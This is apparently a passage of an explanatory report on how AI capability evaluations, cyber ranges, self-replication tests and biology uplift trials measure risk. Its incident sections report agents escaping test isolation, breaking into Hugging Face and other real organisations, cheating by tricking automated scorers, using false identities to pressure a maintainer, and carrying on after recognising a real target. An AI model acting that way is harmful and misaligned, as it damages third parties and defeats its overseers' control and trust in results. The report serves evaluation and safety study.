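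Much work on computers is close to the bottom row because a computer's state is easy to copy. The shop's technician can back up the new server after every stage and restore it when something breaks. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents. Whenever an attempt passes a milestone, the system saves the workspace and a record of what the agent has done and learned, and the next attempt starts from there. In other tasks, a failure can lose more of the work. A cook who overheats the milk loses that batch but still has the rest of the live yoghurt. An intruder whom a company detects and locks out may have to start again.

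### Ten failures at every milestone

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then apply their model to the Gemini result, in which the agent failed ten times at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts an agent could make while these failures still support 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing is at most 1%. Phuong and colleagues had made no claim about repeated attempts.

A set of success rates is plausible if it would produce the 40 recorded failures at least 2.5% of the time. If all four rates are equal, the highest plausible rate solves (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, so p is about 8.8%. If every failure erases all progress, the earlier bound becomes (B − 3) × 0.0881⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof that also covers unequal rates extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10, because at 11 attempts the chance of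 at least four successes exceeds 1%.

The evaluators made 40 runs, and when progress survives, those runs vouch for only ten attempts by someone else. More testing helps surprisingly little in that case:

| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts covered if a failure erases everything | Attempts covered if it erases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
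| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

With four milestones, doubling the number of runs from 10 to 20 raises the first limit about 14-fold but does not quite double the second. An evaluator who doesn't know what a failure would erase should use the last column. The bottom row looks far safer than the others, but this holds only if all six milestones are unavoidable and each is a real, separate obstacle.

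### When the assumptions fail

These limits hold only if the agent succeeds from the prepared states at least as often as it would in actual use, whatever had happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and point out that a milestone test does not check it. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes. For example, a failed import may produce an error message that shows the version of the database, which makes the next attempt easier. An agent that starts each of ten runs with a blank memory never gets this advantage.

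The model also requires that there be no other route to the goal, and the milestone estimates in the tests by Højmark and colleagues were wrong because there was one. If the agent can copy the whole disk, even repeated failures to load the exported database are weak evidence about its chance of moving the website.

A hidden cause that affects several attempts at once can also invalidate the bound. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones in which one hidden factor decides every attempt in a campaign. Suppose one hosting account in ten comes with administrator rights, and the agent always succeeds with those rights and always fails without them. If the evaluator opens a new account for each test run, the agent will pass each milestone 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts. But a real user keeps the same account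 throughout, so an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second, and the true chance is 10%.

With four milestones and the same 10% rates, the hidden cause can make the calculation wrong in either direction:

| Situation | Separate luck at each attempt | One hidden cause |
|---|---|---|
| Four attempts, with no failure allowed | 0.01% | 10% |
| 100 attempts, and a failure erases everything | At most 1% | 10% |
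| 100 attempts, and a failure erases nothing | 99% | 10% |

The hidden cause makes the chance of quick success much higher than the product. It also means that a user with the wrong account will fail however often they try.

Test runs can share causes too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) identifies two likely shared causes when an evaluator launches runs together: common infrastructure, and settings that make the model choose nearly the same words each time. In an extreme case, ten runs amount to one run copied ten times. A single failure at each of four milestones is compatible with success rates of up to 60%, which would give a 13% chance of passing all four in a row. The results would then not support a claim that the risk is below 1%, even for someone with only four attempts. Evaluators can reduce this problem by spreading the runs over different prompts, scaffolds and days.

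### When the agent passes every milestone

Suppose instead that the agent passes all four milestones in all ten runs. If nothing can go wrong between milestones, this is as informative as ten complete successes in a row, because the chance of 40 passes is (p₁p₂p₃p₄)¹⁰. The evaluator could then put the success rate for the whole task above 69% with 97.5% confidence. Random error would matter much less than the links between the milestones, which the evaluator supplied.

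In the website example, the technician who prepares the second state has checked that the files are complete, put them where the next step needs them, and told the agent to load the database next. An agent working alone would have to do all of this itself, and could fail even if it made no mistakes within any milestone. Peng and colleagues note that giving the agent a stage's goal adds information, so it is more than a reset. They also warn that a valid solution to one stage may not fit the prepared start of the next. For instance, if the agent chose a different kind of database in stage two, its success in a stage three built around the original kind would give the evaluator little evidence about whether it could finish the job it had begun.

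Even a small hint can greatly affect an agent's performance. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a security exercise in which they had to find a value, perform a series of other actions and then use it. Intermediate checks showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash never found the value in many runs, although the final results alone suggested that it was bad at reusing it. When given a short message clarifying which services used which kind of connection, it found the value in 95.4% of runs, compared with 65.5% when given an uninformative message of the same length. In a repeat of the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the clarifying message had the opposite effect. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a hint by subtracting a standard amount from the score.

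Passing every milestone shows that the agent can do each stage of the task when it starts from a good state. It also suggests that someone who can connect the stages could finish the task with the agent's help. This matters most if the likely user is an expert, who could check each stage and set up the next. It is weaker evidence about what the agent could do alone or with a novice, who may not know that a stage has gone wrong.

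The evaluator can test the connections between stages by letting the agent run from start to finish on the same task or a harmless stand-in. One confirmed success shows that the agent can get through all the stages in a single run at least once, which no number of passes on separate stages can show. If the unbroken runs fail, comparing them with the separate tests stage by stage helps to locate the problem. For a fixed route, the horizon residual is the sum of ln(qᵢ / rᵢ), where qᵢ is the success rate at stage i from a prepared state and rᵢ is the rate among unbroken runs that reach that stage. A large term shows where the failures appear, but their cause may lie in an earlier stage. For example, if the agent puts a file in the wrong folder in stage one, nothing may fail until the website tries to load that file in stage three.

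## Computer tasks in practice environments and on real systems

Evaluators can let an agent attempt an entire network attack without interruption because they can build a copy of the network and rebuild it afterwards. These copies, called cyber ranges, therefore provide some of the best evidence on whether agents can finish a long, dangerous task. In the summer of 2026, evaluators also got unplanned evidence when companies discovered that agents under test had broken into real organisations. Comparing the practice runs with these break-ins helps show how far success in practice carries over to real targets.

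### What a practice environment removes and supplies

Suppose the shop's owner hires a security tester to find out whether anyone could break into the shop's server, and provides a copy to work on. Nobody is watching the copy, so the tester's mistakes go unnoticed. If the owner has planted a weakness in it, the tester also knows that a long enough search will find one. On the real server, the hosting company might block the tester within a minute, and there might be no weakness to find.

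| In the practice environment | On a real target | Likely error in the estimate for the real target |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds to the attack | Staff or software may lock the intruder out | Too high |
| Conspicuous actions cost nothing | They may set off an alarm | Too high |
| Most machines are part of the puzzle | Most machines lead nowhere | Too high |
| A failed run costs only computing time | A failure may alert the target or expose the attacker | Too high for repeated attempts |
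| The evaluator sets the goal | The attacker has to work out what is worth taking | Too high |
| The agent starts inside the network | The attacker has to get in first | Too high |
| A solution exists | There may be none | Too high for a particular target |
| Only the planned route may work | There may be an easier one | Too low |
| The evaluator caps the computing budget | The attacker can pay for more | Too low |

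Most of these differences make practice environments easier than real systems, but the differences in the last two rows mean that an agent may be capable of more than its range score shows.

A practice range guarantees that a weakness exists, and how much that matters depends on whether the attacker cares which target they hit. Suppose 2% of companies have a weakness that an agent can exploit. If an attacker wants to break into one particular company, there is a 2% chance that it is vulnerable, however good the agent is. If the attacker will settle for any company and tries 200, there is a 98% chance that at least one is vulnerable. A range with a planted weakness is therefore a reasonable model of attacking any available company once a vulnerable one has been found, but a poor model of attacking a particular company.

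### A 32-step attack on a practice network

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and for a later version of Mythos Preview. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for ten independent runs.

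| Model | Complete runs | Success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

Ten runs are enough to show that a model can finish the range, but too few to rank the models that can. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, ten runs of each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The figure for GPT-5.5 has also changed by one run, as *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from Digital Watch, gives AISI's first count as 2 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview is probably better, though, because it was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

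AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. Three complete runs raised Mythos Preview's average. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, which is a little over halfway and only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got. An evaluator who saw only the averages might have wrongly expected Mythos Preview to get two-thirds of the way in every run.

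A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the relevant skill. In April, Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", a test of attacking operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure showed almost nothing about its skill with industrial systems.

The token limit affects all these results. AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI expects that a higher limit would have produced better results. It saw the same effect on a separate set of shorter tasks, where it normally allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these tasks on every attempt with that limit, and all six on every attempt without it. A failure is therefore evidence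 about what the model can do with that many tokens, and an attacker may be able to use more.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs would cost only about $850. If a model succeeds in 30% of runs, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. For an attacker who can keep trying after a failure, the 97% matters more than the 30%. However, a real company might well notice the first failed attempt, which would make later attempts harder.

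AISI concludes from the complete runs that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once it has access to them. It does not claim that the model could attack well-defended ones, because its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software and do not penalize the agent for actions that would set off an alarm.

A small risk of detection at each step would add up over 32 steps. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm that ends the attack. The agent would get through unnoticed 0.95³² = 19% of the time, and a 60% success rate on the practice range would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall only to 43%. An agent that knew about the alarms might also act more carefully. Nobody can work out the right correction from the range alone, because nothing on it measures how conspicuous the agent is.

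By July 2026 the range was becoming too easy for the leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a model could stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. AISI also announced that month that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so anyone counting complete runs needs to check how the agent completed them, as with METR's time horizons.

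AISI is building ranges with monitoring and defenders. Until results from those appear, the closest evidence comes from the security company Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious weaknesses in various targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% for evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The report's title describes a sharp increase in cyber capability, so the nearly unchanged evasion score suggests that a model can get much better at attacking without getting better at staying unnoticed, which a range without defenders would not measure.

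### Copying itself to another computer

Some evaluators test whether a model could replicate itself by copying its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the software it needs, then starting a working copy. They worry that a model that could spread from one computer to another would be hard to switch off.

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI systems could already replicate themselves. They built agents from two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, and told them to replicate. Llama produced a separate, running copy in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. Pan and colleagues contrasted these results with reports from OpenAI and Google, which had rated their own leading models at the lowest level of self-replication risk.

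A second copy did run in the experiment, but the researchers supplied the tools, the instruction to replicate, a machine that held the model's files, and enough hardware for another copy. Nobody was trying to stop the agent. It had to find the files, start a second copy and fix whatever went wrong, which is much like moving the shop's website when you have the passwords to both servers. This is good evidence that the agents could install complicated software, but little evidence that they could get hold of a computer that nobody had given them, or keep a copy running after someone noticed it.

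In defence of Pan and colleagues, Llama and Qwen would not have to steal their own weights, because those are public. Stealing them would be one of the hardest obstacles for a model like Claude or GPT. Llama and Qwen would still have to obtain money or stolen computing power and avoid being shut down, and the experiment did not test whether they could do either.

AISI released RepliBench in April 2025 to test these missing parts. It covers four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of the system that stores them, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there for a long time. The benchmark has 65 tasks in 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models AISI tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the groups, and on the hardest version of 9. Models could rent servers and take weights past simple security, but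 had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

AISI counted a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of passing. Someone renting a server can try again after a failure, but a model caught taking weights out of a company may not be able to.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a rise in success rates on its self-replication tests from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI also judged that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating under real-world conditions. Both can be true because the test environments were simplified, and a model that passes 60% of separate tests may rarely pass all the necessary ones in a row. The conclusion about real-world conditions is a judgement rather than a measurement, so it should be treated as less precise than the 60%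 figure.

The accidents of 2026 are evidence that agents can overcome some of the obstacles to replication, but not that they can replicate. Agents at OpenAI got out of an isolated test environment and onto the internet. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account and tried several ways to get the small sum of money one would cost. All of them failed, but it eventually found a service that did not require a number. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself out of the test or deliberately tried to escape.

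### Agents that reached real systems

The largest incident began at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with each other, but they found ways to get both. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

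According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 parts of the service that processes datasets, obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one group of Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to the research model, which it describes as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

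OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat by tricking it. Neither group examined how deep the intrusion went, so the evidence on that comes mainly from OpenAI's account, though the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's key findings.

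OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, agents gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open.

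The consequences differed:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because a fictional one in the exercise had a name that matched the real company's web address. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into that company's network.
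- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic describes the techniques as basic, involving weaknesses such as poor passwords. The two organisations it managed to reach before its announcement had not noticed anything.

AISI's incident came last, between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately given agents live internet access while testing seven models on two ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found that the most serious attempts all failed and that some other actions had limited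 effects, but it found no evidence of real-world harm.

### What follows from a real break-in

A single confirmed break-in is enough to show that agents can break into real systems without a person directing each step. Nobody had designed the systems at Hugging Face and the other companies for a test, so the objection to every range result, that the designers may have made the network too easy or too tidy, doesn't apply to those intrusions.

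The agents often misunderstood where they were, but that also doesn't matter for this purpose. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly decided it wasn't, partly because it took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as a sign that the environment was staged. This mistake makes it hard to know whether the model would knowingly attack a stranger's company, but it didn't make the company's data any less exposed. Of the three models that Anthropic describes, only the research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on.

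The incidents give hardly any information about how often such attacks would succeed, because none of the published accounts gives the number of serious attempts, including failures. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about 0.004%, but this is not a success rate, because in most of those runs the model presumably never tried to attack anything outside the test. One company out of 9,000 is not a success rate either, because scanning a target is not the same as attacking it.

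AISI's numbers are better and look more like the results of an experiment, but they concern a different question. Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares measure how often an agent went out of bounds, not how often those actions succeeded. They also overstate how much independent evidence there is, because most of the actions belong to one long effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules.

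Evidence about defended targets is thin too. Anthropic's accidental targets had weak passwords and didn't notice the intruder, which suggests they were poorly protected. Hugging Face is a more impressive target because it is a technology company that runs a large public service, and the agents found previously unknown weaknesses along the way. Even so, a successful attack doesn't show how good the defences were, and inferring from the success that they were weak would be circular. The clearest example of a defence holding comes from AISI's case, where the defence was a suspicious person. AISI considers the margin narrow in several cases.

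In all three incidents, the models ran without the filters that developers put on their public products. Anthropic believes those filters would have blocked the behaviour. If so, the incidents are better evidence of what the models can do, and of what someone who had removed the filters or stolen the weights could do with them, than of what an ordinary customer could do.

### Whether the ranges had predicted this

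In April, AISI concluded that a model could attack small, poorly defended networks. Anthropic later disclosed that agents had broken into poorly defended organisations, which fits AISI's conclusion quite well. That conclusion was hardly a forecast, though, because the earliest of these incidents also date from April.

Opus 4.7 also reached a company's live database, although by May the only models that AISI had reported as finishing "The Last Ones" were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anyone who treated a complete run as the point at which a model becomes dangerous to real companies would have wrongly judged Opus 4.7 safe, because reaching that database did not take 32 steps. Ranges test whether an agent can get through a long chain of obstacles, but a real target with one serious weakness may have a very short chain. Like other hard tests, a difficult range is therefore a poor basis for ruling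 out a capability.

Results from the ranges were even less useful for predicting the attack on Hugging Face. AISI's ranges place the agent inside the network, whereas OpenAI's agents had to get out of one environment and into another. Range scores also count each run as a separate attempt by one agent, but the agents at OpenAI shared credentials, tools and findings on their message board, so one agent could begin where another had stopped. In terms of the milestone calculations, a failed run no longer erased the progress. Success rates for isolated agents can badly underestimate a group that works like this, and evaluators who believed their agents were isolated had no reason to correct for it.

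Range results also don't show whether an agent will attack something that nobody asked it to attack, which depends on its behaviour as well as its capability. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "an absolutely wild incident" in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and described what had surprised her.

OpenAI had better warnings than any practice range could have given. In May, agents in training had used the same internal service to leave each other messages, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. The company fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed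 its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. These events were smaller versions of the later one, with the same kind of agent on the same real infrastructure, so nobody had to judge whether a simulation was realistic.

AISI had its own range results and OpenAI's disclosure before its incident began. It admits that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Its staff knew that Mythos Preview could complete both ranges, but they had not anticipated that an agent with internet access for downloading tools would use that access to deceive people.

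High scores don't necessarily lead straight to disasters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. This is a fair point against anyone who predicted one, but a weaker argument about capability, because a public model has safeguards, most customers don't want to attack anyone, and a successful intrusion can go unnoticed, as it did at the companies in Anthropic's disclosure.

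Evaluators can learn more by testing on real or nearly real infrastructure with permission. Over two weeks in 2026, AISI's engineers and security staff used several models to look for faults in a staging copy of its research platform. They found several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The platform is defended, and its builders had not planted that fault. But people worked with the models throughout, so the exercise is evidence of what experts can do with a model's help. It also tested only whether they could find faults, not whether an intruder could have exploited them undetected.

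After its own incident, AISI also tested for this kind of behaviour in simulation. In September it announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. There are too few live-internet runs to show whether such a simulation gives realistic rates. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went out of bounds in one of its 35 live runs, which is compatible with any true rate from about 0.1% to 15%. A closer check would need many more runs on live systems, which AISI has good reasons not to carry out.

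## Novices following model advice in a laboratory

An agent can carry out its own instructions on a computer, but in most laboratories a person has to follow them. The experiment may fail because the advice was wrong or because the person followed it badly. A laboratory trial tests the model and the person together, using a physical result instead of an expert's opinion of a plan.

### An eight-week trial

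*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. Of these novices, 76 were randomly assigned to a group that could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

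The participants attempted five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and growing, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Together, these tasks simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that cannot replicate by itself, and the materials the organisers chose for the separate tasks did not combine into anything hazardous.

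Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. They received safety training, four hours of training in using language models, and a short description of each goal, but no protocol or technical help. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

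The organisers blocked language models for the internet group. They also blocked email and chat for everyone, so that nobody could ask an expert. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the study, the pass mark for virus production was cut to a fifth because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original mark. This change was made before the group assignments were revealed.

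| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks (cell culture, cloning, virus production) | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.759 |

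The P-value is the chance that the model group would do at least this well compared with the internet group if models made no difference. The last row is the main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, and it shows no sign of a benefit.

The cell culture results are the best evidence that models helped. The model group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result near the usual threshold of 0.05 is not strong evidence by itself.

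Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task unaided, an estimated 28% would succeed with language models, with a range of 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less trustworthy than the main measure. Still, it suggests that a very large average benefit is unlikely for these models and participants.

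The result surprised biologists and experienced forecasters, who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Based on their pilot work, the researchers had planned for a larger difference, 18.8% against 40.4%. Readers of Anthropic's plan-writing trial would probably also have expected a larger effect, since people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group in that trial, and the same model was available in the laboratory.

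Even the nine people who finished the core tasks did not make a virus from scratch. They received ready-made DNA for the virus-production task, regardless of what they had produced in the cloning task. Like the agents in the milestone tests, they completed separate stages from prepared starting points, and nobody checked whether they could connect the stages. They also did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. The trial is therefore better evidence about individual laboratory skills than about whether a novice could complete the whole project alone.

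### How people can get further without finishing more often

Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to finishing it. The model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of cloning.

The result of 21 out of 22 is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the four before it, so a group that gets more people started will often stay ahead until the end. The study's own analysis avoids this problem by estimating a single effect for each task. It puts the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is decent evidence of some benefit.

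In cloning, participants had to make two different DNA products, and the model group was ahead until the last step. In that group, 22 people made at least one nearly correct product, compared with 18 in the internet group. Only 12 of the 22 went on to make both products perfectly, compared with 14 of the 18.

One possible reason is that the people a model helps through the early steps can't manage the late ones. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 can reach the last step unaided, and ten of them complete it. In a second group of 100 with the same mix of skills, a model helps another 20 less skilled people reach the last step, but none of them complete it. Twice as many people reach the last step in the second group, but the same number finish.

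Chance may also explain much of the result, because so few people finished. Even if models raised the chance of completing the core tasks from 6.6% to 9.2%, in line with the 1.4-fold estimate, the model group in a trial of this size would have fewer finishers than the internet group about one time in five. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

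Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial's organisers, adds that the chances of success multiply across the three tasks, as they do across milestones. This helps to explain why few people finished, but not why the two groups finished about equally often, because improvements multiply too. The groups were about equal because a smaller share of the model group's virus producers had also completed cloning (four of 14, compared with five of nine in the internet group). If two or three more of the model group's virus producers had completed cloning, the main result would have favoured the model group.

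An intermediate milestone is useful only if people must reach it to complete the task. For virus production, the researchers had originally chosen a milestone based on how many cells had taken up the DNA. In the model group, 10 people reached it but 14 completed the task, so people could evidently succeed without reaching it. For the 22-step analysis, the researchers used a lower threshold instead.

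### Whether the trial understates the help available

The model group averaged 23 prompts a day. Between the second week and the last, their belief that models were helping declined, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This makes sense because a skill such as handling cells without contaminating them is easier to copy from a video than from text. Since the internet group also had YouTube, the trial measures what a model adds to it.

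Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR (2026) that such a trial may underestimate what models can do outside the laboratory. Many people are slow to learn how to use a model well. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped a model find the problem. Outside developers may also need months to build good tools around a model.

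However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This counts against the idea that they only needed to spend more time with the models, though more use might still help, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Participants may have needed to ask better questions, and four hours of general training was perhaps too little to teach them how.

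A determined person could also work for longer than eight weeks, study at home, and ask other people for help, all of which the trial ruled out. But they would not have a stocked laboratory, a list of suitable materials or a free sequencing service. These differences clearly affect how many people would succeed, but their effect on the benefit from a model is less clear. A model might be more useful for finding a supplier than for growing cells, or it might make no difference to someone who cannot afford the equipment.

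### Smaller laboratory studies

The other hands-on studies are too small to settle the matter. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The participants had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and an instrument checked whether they had succeeded.

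Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it (the internet group). Given that four people finished in all, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in o1's favor about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group had succeeded. For the internet group, the paper reports one more success, which would make two, but gives the total as three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's success rate shows what novices can do without expert help.

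The researchers' observations may be more useful than the counts. Most of the failures came on the second day, and everyone who got through that day also finished the third. In earlier trials with a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, the model often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake. Its answers were so detailed that a grader marking a written protocol might well have given them extra points, but participants complained that reading all the detail slowed the work down.

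Anthropic and AISI have also run laboratory studies. Hong and colleagues group them with the Los Alamos pilot as studies that were short, had at most ten participants, or both. All of these studies, like the large trial, involved novices. Righetti, writing for METR, points out that studying teams of experts would be much harder, partly because success is harder to define when the work is new.

### The same kind of help at a computer

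Novices gained much more from models when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biological problems using either the internet alone or the internet and models. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Several of the models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were also available in the Active Site trial.

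Access to models made the novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the tests had scores from experts who used only the internet, and novices with models beat those experts on three. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without models. This removes differences in ability between the two conditions, but ten people are a narrow sample of novices. Another 47 people, who had programming experience, worked on the long problems, usually one each.

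The multiplier of 4.16 may also overstate how much the gain helps someone who needs a right answer. According to the critical commentary *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them. The ratio of those rates is 3.4, so 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people or questions. The gain is about 12 percentage points, slightly less than the model group's 13.6-point lead in cell culture. The ratio for cell culture was only 1.25 because more than half of the internet group also succeeded.

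Models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that assisted novices averaged 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well below the 43.8% that o3 had scored alone. If the questions were about equally hard, the synergy ratio S was roughly 0.64, so the novices would have done better to copy o3's answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants were not making full use of the models' abilities. A novice who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one or keep asking until the model changes it.

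The long-form virology test was badly suited to measuring uplift because novices received the published paper describing the method they needed, but the models did not. Zhang and colleagues compare the exercise to interpreting a paper with or without a model's help, and expect that this setup reduced the benefit they could measure. A lack of improvement on that test would be weak evidence that models can't help someone who has to find the method first.

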